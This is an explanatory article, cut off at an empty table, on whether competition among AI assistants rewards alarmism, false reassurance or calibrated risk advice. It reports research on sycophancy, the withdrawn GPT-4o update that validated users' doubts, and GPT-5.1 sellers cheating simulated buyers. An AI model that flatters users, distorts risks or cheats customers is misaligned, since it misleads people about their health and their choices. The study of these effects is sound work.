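# Whether Competition Among AI Assistants Rewards Alarmism or False Reassurance

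## What alarmism and false reassurance are, and how assistant companies compete

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and others include Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. People ask these programs about possible dangers, such as a symptom, a shaky investment, or a war in the news. The companies behind them compete for users, and a company may gain or lose users by making dangers sound bigger or smaller than they are. Researchers disagree about whether competition favors exaggerating dangers or playing them down.

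Suppose a user writes that one calf has been sore and swollen since a long flight, and asks whether to worry. Suppose also that of every 100 people who send this description, 10 have a blood clot in a deep vein, which is serious, and 90 have a strain or some other harmless swelling. These odds are invented, and the real ones depend on age, medical history and many other factors.

A calibrated answer presents a risk as no larger or smaller than the evidence available to the assistant supports. Here, it might read: "This is most likely a strain, but about 10 in 100 people with what you describe have a clot. Clots are treatable but can become dangerous without treatment, so get the leg looked at today. If you become short of breath or your chest hurts, call an ambulance."

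Alarmism means presenting the risk as larger or more urgent than the evidence supports: "These are the classic signs of a clot, which can travel to your lungs and kill you. Call an ambulance now." False reassurance makes the risk look smaller or less urgent than it is: "Legs often swell on flights and it's almost always harmless. Put your feet up, drink some water and see how it feels in a week or two."

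The calibrated answer is that a clot is unlikely but the user should still see a doctor the same day. A 10 in 100 chance of a clot is worth an afternoon in a waiting room, even though nine in ten of those visits will turn out to have been unnecessary. So urgent advice is not necessarily alarmist, and "probably nothing" can be accurate. Medical researchers have separate terms for errors in the advice itself: over-triage is advising more urgent care than doctors judge right, and under-triage is advising less.

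Whether an answer is alarmist or falsely reassuring depends on the evidence available when the user asked, not on the outcome. Of 100 users told to put their feet up and drink water, 90 will see their leg get better, and many of those will think the assistant was right.

Both of the bad answers above leave out the odds, but an assistant can also state the odds correctly and still mislead. "A one in ten chance of a potentially fatal clot" and "a 90% chance that it's nothing" describe the same leg. Three paragraphs on what a clot does to the lungs leave a different impression from three paragraphs of harmless causes, even if both end with the same number. Omissions can mislead too. If users aren't told that clots are treatable, 10 in 100 sounds more frightening than it should, and if they aren't told the warning signs, they don't know when to start worrying. The advice that follows the number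 also matters. "Ten in 100, so call an ambulance" is alarmist and "ten in 100, so keep an eye on it for a fortnight" is falsely reassuring, yet both would get full marks on a test that checked only the stated probability.

### Agreeing with a frightened user

False reassurance overlaps with sycophancy, which means moving an answer toward what the user believes or wants to hear. But the two differ when the user is scared, because a sycophantic answer may confirm the fear.

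Imagine two people with the same sore calf. One thinks it is nothing and would put the chance of a clot at 1 in 100. The other lost an uncle to a clot and would put it at 60 in 100. These starting beliefs are their priors. An assistant that shades its answer toward the prior will falsely reassure the first person and alarm the second, out of one and the same habit. The reverse habit is also possible. Exaggeration, in the sense that matters here, means moving an answer farther from the user's prior than the evidence supports, in whichever direction that happens to be. With made-up numbers, the chance of a clot (out of 100) that each kind of answer would convey looks like this:

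| User | Prior | Sycophantic answer | Calibrated answer | Exaggerated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 | 3 | 10 | 25 |
| Frightened | 60 | 40 | 10 | 2 |

Only the calibrated column is the same for both people. Every answer in the other columns has a slant, which in the economics of news means the gap between what a source reports and what its evidence shows.

Companies have seen sycophantic assistants reinforce users' gloom. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, lists "validating doubts" and "reinforcing negative emotions" among the update's faults, alongside flattery.

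*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment that measures sycophancy in both directions. Each of 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of thirty, which included dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments and forecasting the stock market. Before any chat, participants said which way they were leaning, such as toward sending the stranger little or nothing or toward sending a substantial amount. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the leaning than if it opposed it. Over all the tasks, it gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. These were mostly economic choices, so the size of the tilt may not carry over to medical scares, but the method of asking for the leaning first and then counting the arguments on each side does.

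In the definition's phrase "believes or wants to hear", the belief and the wish can conflict. They are the same for the calm user, but the frightened user believes that the leg has a clot in it and very much wants to hear that it doesn't. An assistant will alarm this person if it agrees with the belief and falsely reassure them if it says what they want to hear. Much of the disagreement about competition is over which of these responses users reward.

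### How an assistant gets its manner

Several rounds of training shape how an assistant answers the question about the calf, and nobody at the company writes the answer itself. OpenAI describes this training fairly plainly for ChatGPT.

The company first pretrains a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model has learned a great deal of medicine, forum panic and breezy wellness advice, and it can continue a text in any of those styles. The company then fine-tunes the base model on a broad set of example answers, some written by people and some by existing AI models, which narrows its style to one recognisable as an assistant's.

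The next step is reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, a set of reward signals scores the answers, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. To measure what users like, companies can use preference data, which records which of two answers a person liked better, or the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. The outcome depends on how much each signal counts. OpenAI calls choosing the right set of signals "a difficult question" and doesn't publish how much weight each one gets.

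Suppose that people comparing answers about sore calves tend to pick advice to put their feet up and drink water over advice to see a doctor today. If training gives enough weight to these preferences, it will make the comforting answer more common, even if no one decided to play down blood clots. If people instead tend to pick advice to call an ambulance because it seems more thorough, the same process will make alarming answers more common.

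Before release, the company tries the new version on fixed sets of test questions, has expert staff talk to it, and runs safety checks. Finally, it runs an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to different users and compares the users' behaviour. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A typical usage measure in software is the return rate, the share of users who come back within a day or a week.

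So competition for users can affect how an assistant responds in at least two ways, through reward signals that track what users like and through A/B tests that help decide which version the company ships. Both measure users' reactions within seconds or days, without recording outcomes such as whether the user had a clot.

### The market in late 2026

Two assistants have more than a billion users each. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from 29 September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users for the company. A month later Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported more than one billion monthly users for the Gemini app, up from 650 million a year before, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. A billion monthly users is easier to reach than a billion weekly users, because someone who opens an app once a month appears in every monthly count but in only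 about one weekly count in four. Google's figure also includes use of the app across its whole ecosystem, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users* explains. Conlon and Schwardmann note that several competitors report hundreds of millions of users.

AI assistants' shares of use are changing quickly. The measurement firm Comscore tracks how Americans divide their prompts (the messages they type) among seven assistants. It uses an opt-in panel of between 500,000 and a million people, according to *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* (Guaglione, 2026). Between January and June 2026, ChatGPT's share fell from 70% to 50%, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30% and Claude's from 2% to 11%, leaving 9% for the other four together. Comscore gave no margin of error, as Rijo points out, but a drop of 20 percentage points in five months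 is hard to explain as noise.

ChatGPT's audience has grown even as its market share has fallen, because the whole market is growing. Its American audience across devices rose from 59 million to 99 million in the year to June, according to Comscore figures in Keys (2026, *Comscore*). A Pew Research Center survey, reported in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026), found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. Heavy use is growing faster. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. A company can therefore grow by taking users from a rival, attracting people who have never used an assistant, or getting existing users to come back more often, and an answer that helps with one of these may not help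 with the others.

Most users pay nothing. In early 2026, ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users and just over 50 million subscribers, or about one subscriber for every 18 users. Advertising now helps pay for the free version. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* lists it as a source of income alongside subscriptions, business sales and metered access for software developers. Free users also often get a weaker product. Rijo reports that since 9 October 2026, free Gemini accounts have had only Flash-Lite, the smallest of Google's models in the app, while the new Gemini 4 Argon is for paying customers. The person with the sore calf is therefore quite likely to get an answer from a small model. If that answer misjudges the danger, the cause may be the model's limited ability rather than what users reward.

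Business customers matter out of proportion to their number. They brought in over 40% of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026, and the company expected them to bring in as much as consumers by the end of the year. It has since claimed to have more than two million business customers, according to CTV News. Alphabet said on its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* that it had sold over eight million seats of Gemini Enterprise, its version for workplaces, in four months. Business users often don't choose their own assistant. *The AI You’re Given vs. the AI You Chose* (Webster, 2026) describes a survey in which Microsoft's Copilot ranks first at work, but the ranking changes completely when workers can pick for themselves.

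Trying a second assistant costs almost nothing, and most users seem to have done it. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a small survey of 170 active users, 82.4% used two or more assistants and 52.9% used three or more. About 31% of the Claude users (14 of 45) had switched to it from another assistant, compared with under 9% of the ChatGPT users. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) distinguishes trial from functional reliance, where a person sends tasks to more than one assistant. Functional reliance is what would put a company under pressure from day to day. Claude's figures show how far the two can differ. Its desktop conversations in the Comscore data rose from 1.1 million in October 2025 to nearly 40 million in April, then fell to 22.3 million by June. Some of the drop may be seasonal, since Gemini also slowed in early summer, but many people also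 appear to have tried Claude and left.

Four interviewees in *One Is Not Enough* (2026) used one assistant to check another when they needed a reliable answer. One of them took ChatGPT's output to Gemini for supporting evidence, then went back to ChatGPT for a verdict. But another of the four stayed with Gemini for his hobbies because it "knows I'm crazy about birds" and teaching a new assistant about himself would have been too much work. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes that the more an assistant's memory stores about a person, the harder it is for that person to leave, and that a right to transfer the data to a rival would make leaving easier. This claim is theoretical, but it fits MediaPost's *OpenAI Loyalty Settles In, Reshapes Advertising, Marketing Funnel* (2026), which reports that many consumers are settling into routines with one preferred chatbot.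 Memory probably discourages switching most in health. A user who has spent a year telling one assistant about medicines and test results has a good reason to ask it about a calf problem too, even though a second opinion would take only a minute to get.

The swings in market share are poor evidence about tone. People choose an assistant for its price, for how well it writes code, or because it came with their phone, and how it talks about blood clots may hardly enter into it. What competition does to the description of danger is a narrower question, and there are four main positions on it:

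1. Competition rewards false reassurance, because people prefer comforting answers and companies train and select their models on what people prefer.
2. Competition rewards alarm, because frightening answers hold attention and bring users back with more questions.
3. Competition rewards agreement with whatever the user already believes, so that calm users hear that all is well and anxious ones hear that they were right to worry.
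4. Competition rewards accuracy, because users can compare answers with one another and with what later happens, and will leave an assistant that keeps getting dangers wrong.

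## The case that competition rewards false reassurance

People enjoy expecting things to turn out well, and many avoid finding out otherwise. If the people who compare an assistant's answers therefore prefer reassuring ones, the preference data will reflect that, and training can turn a slight preference into a strong tendency to reassure. The company then has little commercial reason to correct this tendency, because its users like it too. The economics behind this argument is well developed, but the evidence that raters prefer comfort, as opposed to agreement, is much more limited.

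### Why people value pleasant beliefs

In standard economic theory, a belief is useful only for making decisions. A person's belief about a sore calf matters because it affects whether they see a doctor. In 2001 the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy extended the theory to include feelings people have before they know the outcome, such as hope and dread. In the extended theory, a week spent dreading a clot leaves someone worse off, even if the scan turns out to be clear. *Anticipatory Utility*, a web page of abstracts from this line of research, also describes a model of AIDS policy that takes people's fear of testing into account.

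In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) worked out which beliefs would make a person happiest over time, counting the pleasure of looking forward to things. Optimism adds to this pleasure but leads to worse decisions. They found that a little optimism usually makes people happier overall, because the pleasure grows in proportion to the error in the belief, while the damage to decisions is tiny at first and grows roughly with the square of the error.

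Suppose that an error of size e gives a person 10e units of pleasure but loses them e² units through bad decisions. An error of 1 gains 10 units and loses 1. The best error is 5, which gains 50 and loses 25, and an error of 10 brings no net gain. If errors did four times as much harm, the best error would be 1.25. The numbers are invented, but Brunnermeier and Parker predict that people's beliefs are more accurate when they have more to lose.

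In the calf example, someone who underestimates a 10 in 100 chance of a clot as 8 in 100 feels slightly better and still sees a doctor, so the optimism does no harm, but if they put the chance at 1 in 100, they stay at home.

In this model, people become optimistic unconsciously, without an adviser, and can't tell that they are biased. Applying the model to AI assistants assumes that people will also welcome optimism from an adviser. That seems plausible, but someone who knowingly picks a flattering adviser has good reason not to believe the flattery.

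Research on avoidance comes closer to showing that people act on a taste for reassurance. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, review studies of people who avoid information, sometimes even when it is useful and free. It matters that the information is free, because someone who skips an expensive test may only want to save money. Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the review mentions dieters who prefer not to see the calories in a dessert and people at high risk of a disease who skip screening. Kőszegi (2003), in *Health anxiety and patient behavior*, models a patient whose anxiety keeps her away from the doctor.

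*The Impact of Health-Related Emotions on Belief Formation and Behavior* presents a model in which people want information when they are fairly sure they are well and avoid it when they are fairly sure they are ill. If that is right, calm users readily ask about a swollen leg, expecting to hear that it's nothing, while many frightened users never ask. The model also accounts for hypochondriacs and people who use too much medical care, so strong feelings about health don't always produce a demand for comfort.

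### A caring doctor whose patients see through her

Advisers respond to these feelings. Kőszegi, in *Emotional Agency* (2006), studies a doctor who wants only what is best for her patient, which removes the usual explanations for bad advice, such as fees. The doctor knows how healthy the patient is and recommends one of two actions. In one of Kőszegi's examples, a patient with healthy blood sugar can go on living as before, and a patient with high blood sugar should change how he lives. The patient's well-being has two parts:

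well-being = w × (the health he expects) + (1 − w) × (the health he gets)

Here w, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of feelings.

If a patient's blood sugar is barely too high, telling him to carry on as before does almost no physical harm and makes him much more hopeful, because he concludes that he is one of the healthy patients. So the doctor tells him to carry on. She does the same for somewhat sicker patients, up to the point where the harm from wrong advice, weighted by 1 − w, equals the gain in hope, weighted by w.

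To see how large the effect can be, suppose that 100 patients are spread evenly from very ill to perfectly healthy and that the sickest 50 should change how they live. Suppose also that the harm from wrong advice grows steadily with a patient's distance from the dividing line. For the sickest patient, it equals the whole difference in health between the sickest and the healthiest. Kőszegi's condition then gives these results:

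| Weight of feelings (w) | Harm from wrong advice | Patients the doctor tells to change, of the 50 who should |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | as above | 50 |
| 0.2 | as above | 44 |
| 0.5 | as above | 28 |
| 0.5 | ten times as large | 48 |

Patients in this model know that the doctor softens bad news, so they realize that "carry on as before" now covers some people who are ill and that "change how you live" now means serious trouble. Both recommendations are therefore worse news than they would be from a blunt doctor. On average, the softening brings no comfort, and it harms health. The advice also gets worse as patients' feelings get stronger.

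Kőszegi also considers naive patients, who take the advice at face value. The doctor slants her advice for them too, and because they believe it, they feel better than patients who see through her. This makes false reassurance a much better product when customers are naive, though the patients' health still suffers as w rises.

The doctor may behave differently if she can prove what she knows, for instance by showing a blood-pressure reading. If patients can't tell whether she has a result to show, she may share good news, keep quiet about moderately bad news, and share very bad news so that they act on it. A 10 in 100 chance of a clot might well count as moderately bad news.

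Comforting advice can mean more medical care. For a patient with advanced cancer, aggressive treatment makes sense only if there is a reasonable hope of survival, so recommending it gives the patient hope. A doctor who wants to spare the patient's feelings will recommend it too often. An assistant could likewise give false reassurance and over-triage in the same answer.

In Kőszegi's model, patients can't choose their doctor. He leaves open whether competition would make doctors soften bad news less or more, which is the relevant question for AI assistants.

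### What raters reward

The claim that people's tastes reach assistants through preference data rests mainly on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the answer they liked better. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these labels. It predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on pairs not used to fit it, about the same accuracy as a large AI model trained on the same data.

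No single feature of an answer changed its chance of winning a comparison by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, though an authoritative tone had a larger one in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favored truthful answers, other things being equal.

A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. A user stated each misconception and asked for a comment, and the researchers compared a persuasive answer that agreed with a truthful one that disagreed. They scored the answers with the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2, a program that learns from comparisons to predict which answers people will like. The agreeing answer scored higher 95% of the time when the truthful answer only corrected the user. When the truthful answer also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but the agreeing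 answer still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

The 95% figure probably partly reflects effort and polish, since the agreeing answers were the best of 4,096 attempts and the bare corrections gave no details. For the sore calf, it suggests that "see a doctor today" on its own would lose to a warm paragraph about harmless swelling, but a calibrated answer that gives its reasons would have a decent chance.

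Human raters in the same experiment also tended to choose the true answer with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, and they couldn't look anything up. Most raters would be in a similar position with medical answers, where a confident "almost always harmless" is hard to fault without checking.

Sharma and colleagues draw their conclusions about agreement, although optimism was one of the paper's 23 features. Agreement soothes a calm user but can alarm a frightened one, so their findings support the false-reassurance case only where users start out calm.

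Raters also have less at stake than users. A rater comparing two answers about a swollen leg is not the patient, and may not feel the dread that makes comfort valuable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) conjectures that the bias toward agreement is stronger when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistaken belief. If so, thumbs-up ratings are more biased than paid raters' judgments, since they come from the people who asked the questions.

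Companies may not catch such a bias by checking whether raters agree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias. If all of them are tired, or all are relaxed, their verdicts will match and the data will look clean.

### How training amplifies a small taste

Under the standard mathematics of training, a model can learn to give the soothing answer nearly every time even if raters choose it only 55 times in 100.

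The calculation starts with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns comparisons into scores. It gives each answer a reward r and assumes that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. If the soothing answer wins 55 of 100 comparisons, the gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

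Training then adjusts the model to earn more reward, with a penalty for straying too far from the model it started as. Without a penalty, the model would give only the highest-scoring answer. Suppose there are just two possible answers, soothing and calibrated. Let q be the share of soothing answers before training, p the share afterwards, g the reward gap, and b the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the p that makes this as large as possible:

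p × g − b × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The part in square brackets measures how far the new mix of answers is from the old one. At the best p, a slightly larger share of soothing answers would add as much penalty as reward, which gives:

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × exp(g/b)

So training multiplies the odds of the soothing answer by exp(g/b). With the 55-to-45 taste, the results are:

| Penalty b | Odds multiplied by | Soothing share after training, from 50% | Soothing share after training, from 10% |
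|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% | 86% |

When b is 1 and the model starts from an even split, training reproduces the raters' 55 to 45 preference. Smaller penalties widen that gap. At b = 0.05, the model almost never gives the calibrated answer, even though almost half of the raters' votes went to it.

The formula favors whichever answer raters prefer once all their tastes are added up, so it would amplify a taste for alarm or accuracy just as strongly as a taste for comfort. Suppose that soothing is worth 0.20 to raters, but that they would choose the accurate answer 60% of the time if tone were equal. Accuracy is then worth ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41, which leaves the accurate answer ahead by about 0.20. At b = 0.1, the soothing share falls from 50% to 11%.

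Strong dislikes count for a lot in that sum. Shapira and colleagues show that the direction of a small amount of training depends on the average log-odds, not on which kind of answer wins most comparisons. Suppose raters prefer the soothing answer 55 to 45 in nine comparisons out of ten, but in the tenth, 95 in 100 reject it as reckless. The average is then about −0.11, and training moves the model away from soothing answers. If raters can recognise dangerous reassurance, a few cases of it can outweigh a general preference for a gentle tone.

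The formula assumes unlimited comparison data, a reward model that fits the data exactly, and training that finds the true optimum. In practice, reward models make errors, which hard training can exploit, and companies combine several reward signals. The result also depends on the starting model. If it gives the soothing answer once in 1,000 times, training raises that share to less than 1%, even at b = 0.1.

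Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then generated several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, a simple way to optimize for reward. As predicted, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher. It fell on the others, which were the majority.

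Sharma and colleagues had also found mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, while picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers reduced others. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so preference data can't be the only cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. The base models largely lacked the habit of dropping an answer when the user objects, but every version with later training had it. This is consistent with the claim that preference training amplifies sycophancy, but doesn't prove it, because the later training also includes example answers. The paper also reports a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin.

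Competition affects training through the company's choices, such as how small to set b and how much weight to give to what users like. A company that fears losing users has a reason to set both in favor of user approval, and OpenAI has partly blamed its withdrawn GPT-4o update on giving too much weight to short-term user feedback. But a company can also correct the drift by penalizing agreement. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement, provided the company can reliably detect it. Whether a company wants to apply that penalty depends on how users respond to its product.

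### When reassurance backfires

Users seem to like agreeable assistants at first, as Myra Cheng and colleagues found in experiments published in *Science* in 2026. But the most obvious weakness in the case that competition rewards false reassurance is that someone who follows an assistant's advice to rest and ends up in hospital will probably remember it, and so will their family.

Users' chance of discovering false reassurance depends on how common the danger is. If an assistant reassures everyone with a sore calf, 10 in 100 learn that it was wrong. A user who asks ten unrelated questions with the same odds, and is reassured each time, has about a 65% chance of catching at least one wrong answer. If each danger has odds of 1 in 1,000, the chance falls to about 1%. The other 99% see only an assistant that was kind and turned out to be right. Bad experiences can therefore discourage false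 reassurance about common problems, but much less so about rare disasters.

A larger possible loss, however, should reduce false reassurance. Brunnermeier and Parker expect less wishful thinking when mistakes do more harm, and in the Kőszegi example above, making mistakes ten times as harmful brought the doctor almost back to honest advice. Both models therefore predict the least false reassurance about urgent dangers such as a blood clot, and more where a mistake does little harm or where nothing the user does would help. An assistant's training may not follow this pattern, because the doctor in Kőszegi's model weighs the harm to her patient, while a reward model reflects that harm only if raters noticed it.

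Users may also learn to discount a soothing assistant, as Kőszegi's patients do with their doctor. Once people expect to hear "it's probably nothing" whatever the symptom, the phrase stops comforting them, and the company has given up accuracy for no gain. A company is better placed than a doctor to avoid this problem. Kőszegi's doctor would do better if she could commit in advance to blunt advice, but she is tempted to soothe each new patient. A company settles much of its assistant's manner during training, before any particular user asks a question. Bluntness could attract users who can recognise it, but naive users give the company no such incentive, and the first 90 soothed users whose legs get better have little reason to become less naive.

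A company that wants to look reliable won't necessarily give accurate answers either. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company whose users leave once they have enough evidence that its assistant is less reliable than advertised. A well-informed assistant relies less on what everyone already believes, so its answers tend to be farther from what users expect. If users check every answer equally often, a weaker assistant does best by imitating this and moving its own answers farther from what they expect. For the user who puts the chance of a clot at 1 in 100, that would mean exaggerating the danger. This result is theoretical, and it changes if users mostly check the answers that surprise them.

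## The case that competition rewards alarm

Bad news attracts attention, so competition can reward exaggerating a danger even apart from the need to look well informed. If assistants compete as newspapers and websites do, the answer about the sore calf should drift toward "these are the classic signs of a clot". The evidence for this comes mostly from neighboring markets, such as news, car repair and companion apps. Those markets often do reward exaggeration, but few involve a person who has already asked a question and is waiting for the answer.

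### Bad news and its audience

The best evidence on news comes from Upworthy, a website that pioneered clickbait. Its editors often wrote 25 headlines for a story, then showed the most promising ones at random to different visitors and compared the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these trials, covering about 54,000 headlines and 205 million views. The study used standard lists of positive and negative words to count how many of each appeared in every headline. Each trial compared headlines for the same story, so the results reflect the wording rather than how bad the events were.

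In relative terms, each extra negative word in a headline of average length (about 15 words) raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would bring about 32 more clicks per 100,000 views. That gain is tiny for any one story, but a site that tests every headline can accumulate a great many of them.

A headline can be negative without exaggerating a danger. The most common negative words in the sample were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", and the dictionary also counted "ridiculous", "fake" and a swearword in a headline about cannabis. Upworthy's headlines also drew fewer clicks as the site aged, which Robertson and colleagues attributed to the style losing its novelty. Alarming answers might lose their appeal in the same way.

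Bad news also has a stronger effect on the body, at least on average. Stuart Soroka, Patrick Fournier and Lilach Nir (2019) showed people in several countries seven BBC World News stories in random order. Skin conductance and heart rate variability were higher during negative stories. But the difference wasn't statistically significant in every country, and it varied greatly from person to person, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content*. The researchers concluded that positive news has a large audience too. For assistants, the variation may matter more than the average, because an assistant that remembers its users could alarm only the people who respond to alarm, whereas a newspaper prints the same front page for everybody.

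Other research on news is mixed. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* finds that the pattern holds for sharing as well as clicking, but *How COVID-19 News Affect Older Adults’ Mental Health* reports a positivity bias in older people. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, another study of headline trials, describes earlier findings on emotion as conflicting, since people post more about happy things on Twitter but politically interested readers tend to pick cynical and negative stories.

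Coverage of Covid-19 comes closer to alarmism in the strict sense, because its tone didn't follow the evidence. For *Why Is All COVID-19 News Bad News?* (2020), Sacerdote, Sehgal and Cook trained a program to recognise phrases typical of positive and negative stories, using 200 articles that human readers had judged strongly positive or strongly negative. They then ran it on about 20,000 articles from January to July 2020. It classed 91% of stories from major US outlets as negative, against 54% from major English-language outlets elsewhere. The share of negative stories didn't rise and fall with new cases. From late April to late June, when the researchers say US cases were falling, major US outlets ran 5.3 stories mentioning increases for every story mentioning decreases.

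The method may inflate the gap between countries. The program learned to treat "White House" as a sign of a negative article, so American stories could score as negative just for mentioning the American government. Adjusting for article length and date cuts the gap to 25 percentage points. Major US outlets are also more negative by a plain count of negative words, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

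Sacerdote and colleagues conclude that the outlets were giving readers what they wanted. Their evidence is that the most-read articles in *The New York Times* were even more negative, especially about Covid. But the most-read lists cover only one month, after the main sample ends, and a story can become popular because editors put it at the top of the page. A bigger problem is that the foreign outlets, which include *The Sun*, the *Daily Mirror* and *The Times of India*, also compete hard for readers, so competition alone can't explain why American coverage was so much gloomier.

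### Experts who sell the remedy

A mechanic who exaggerates a fault can sell a bigger repair. Economists call such a repair a credence good because the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways to cheat. The seller can overtreat (replace an engine that only needed oil), overcharge (add oil but bill for an engine) or undertreat (add oil to a car that needs an engine). The paper cites a survey which estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. A Swiss study found that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a doctor's relative was.

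Customers in this model complain only about undertreatment, because the car still won't start. Someone who gets a needless new engine leaves satisfied. Similarly, in the calf example, a user who is falsely reassured about a clot will find out, but one who calls an ambulance and turns out to have a strain will mostly feel relieved. A company that wants to avoid complaints or lawsuits therefore has some reason to overstate the danger.

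Even so, Dulleck and Kerschbamer's main result is that competition can keep experts honest, under these conditions:

- Customers all have the same odds of a major problem and value a repair equally.
- A customer who gets a diagnosis from an expert also has the treatment there.
- Either customers can verify which treatment they received, or the expert is liable for leaving the problem unsolved.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), a minor treatment costs the seller 2 and a major one costs 6. Half the customers need each, and a solved problem is worth 10 to the customer. Suppose customers can verify which treatment they received. A seller who charges 3 for the minor treatment and 8 for the major one makes a profit of 1 on the minor and 2 on the major, so customers should expect to hear that every problem is major. A seller who charges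 3 and 7 makes 1 either way and has no reason to lie. Customers who can work this out from the prices prefer the second seller. They pay 5 on average and come out 5 ahead, whereas a seller who gave everyone the major treatment at 7 would leave them only 3 ahead.

Liability works through a flat price. If the seller has to solve every problem and charges 5 for each, calling a minor problem major brings in no extra money. Without liability or verification, the theory predicts that sellers will do the cheap job and bill for the expensive one, overstating the problem while undertreating it.

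In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's account, relaxing the first condition brings overtreatment back, but the cause is a lack of competition. A monopolist who can offer different price lists honestly diagnoses customers who probably have a minor problem, and sells the rest the major treatment without a proper diagnosis. An assistant that told everyone to see a doctor, whatever the details, would be doing something similar.

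Companies that offer AI assistants mostly sell advice, not treatment. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee whether the assistant suspects a strain or a clot, so the company lacks a mechanic's motive to find problems it can charge to fix. Societies often separate advice from treatment on purpose, for example by having pharmacies sell the drugs that doctors prescribe. A company would have the mechanic's motive if it earned a commission on clinic bookings, or if its income grew with the number of questions a worried user asked. But a flat fee can tempt the company to skimp instead, since a careful answer costs more to produce and users may not notice the difference.

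Erlei and Meub also had AI models play both sides of this market. Four GPT-5.1 sellers competed for four GPT-5.1 buyers, either once or over 16 rounds. With no instructions about whose interests to serve, the sellers tended to cheat when the rules allowed it. Repeated competition lowered prices but didn't reduce the cheating, because buyers looked for low prices and ignored what the price list revealed about sellers' motives. Letting buyers recognise sellers who had cheated them made little consistent difference. Instructions to care about buyers' welfare nearly ended the cheating. Sellers told to dislike unequal outcomes almost never undertreated in the repeated markets, but they overtreated much more, so a well-meaning adviser may also overtreat.

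Human buyers may be harder to exploit than simulated ones. Erlei and Meub cite an earlier experiment by Erlei, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), in which people trusted AI experts less than human experts when they couldn't see the AI's objective. When customers could see it, well-meaning human experts who delegated their decisions to the AI could win business from selfish ones.

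### Training models to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether competing for an audience makes language models less honest. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o mini simulated the audience by playing 20 characters, each of whom compared two messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose one.

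The researchers trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it, and discarded the losing message. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each audience member had written about the two messages. This could teach it which parts of a pitch had worked. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages against the source material for false claims and other problems.

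The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is how many percentage points above 50% the trained model scored in head-to-head contests with its untrained version.

| Task and model | Gain | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
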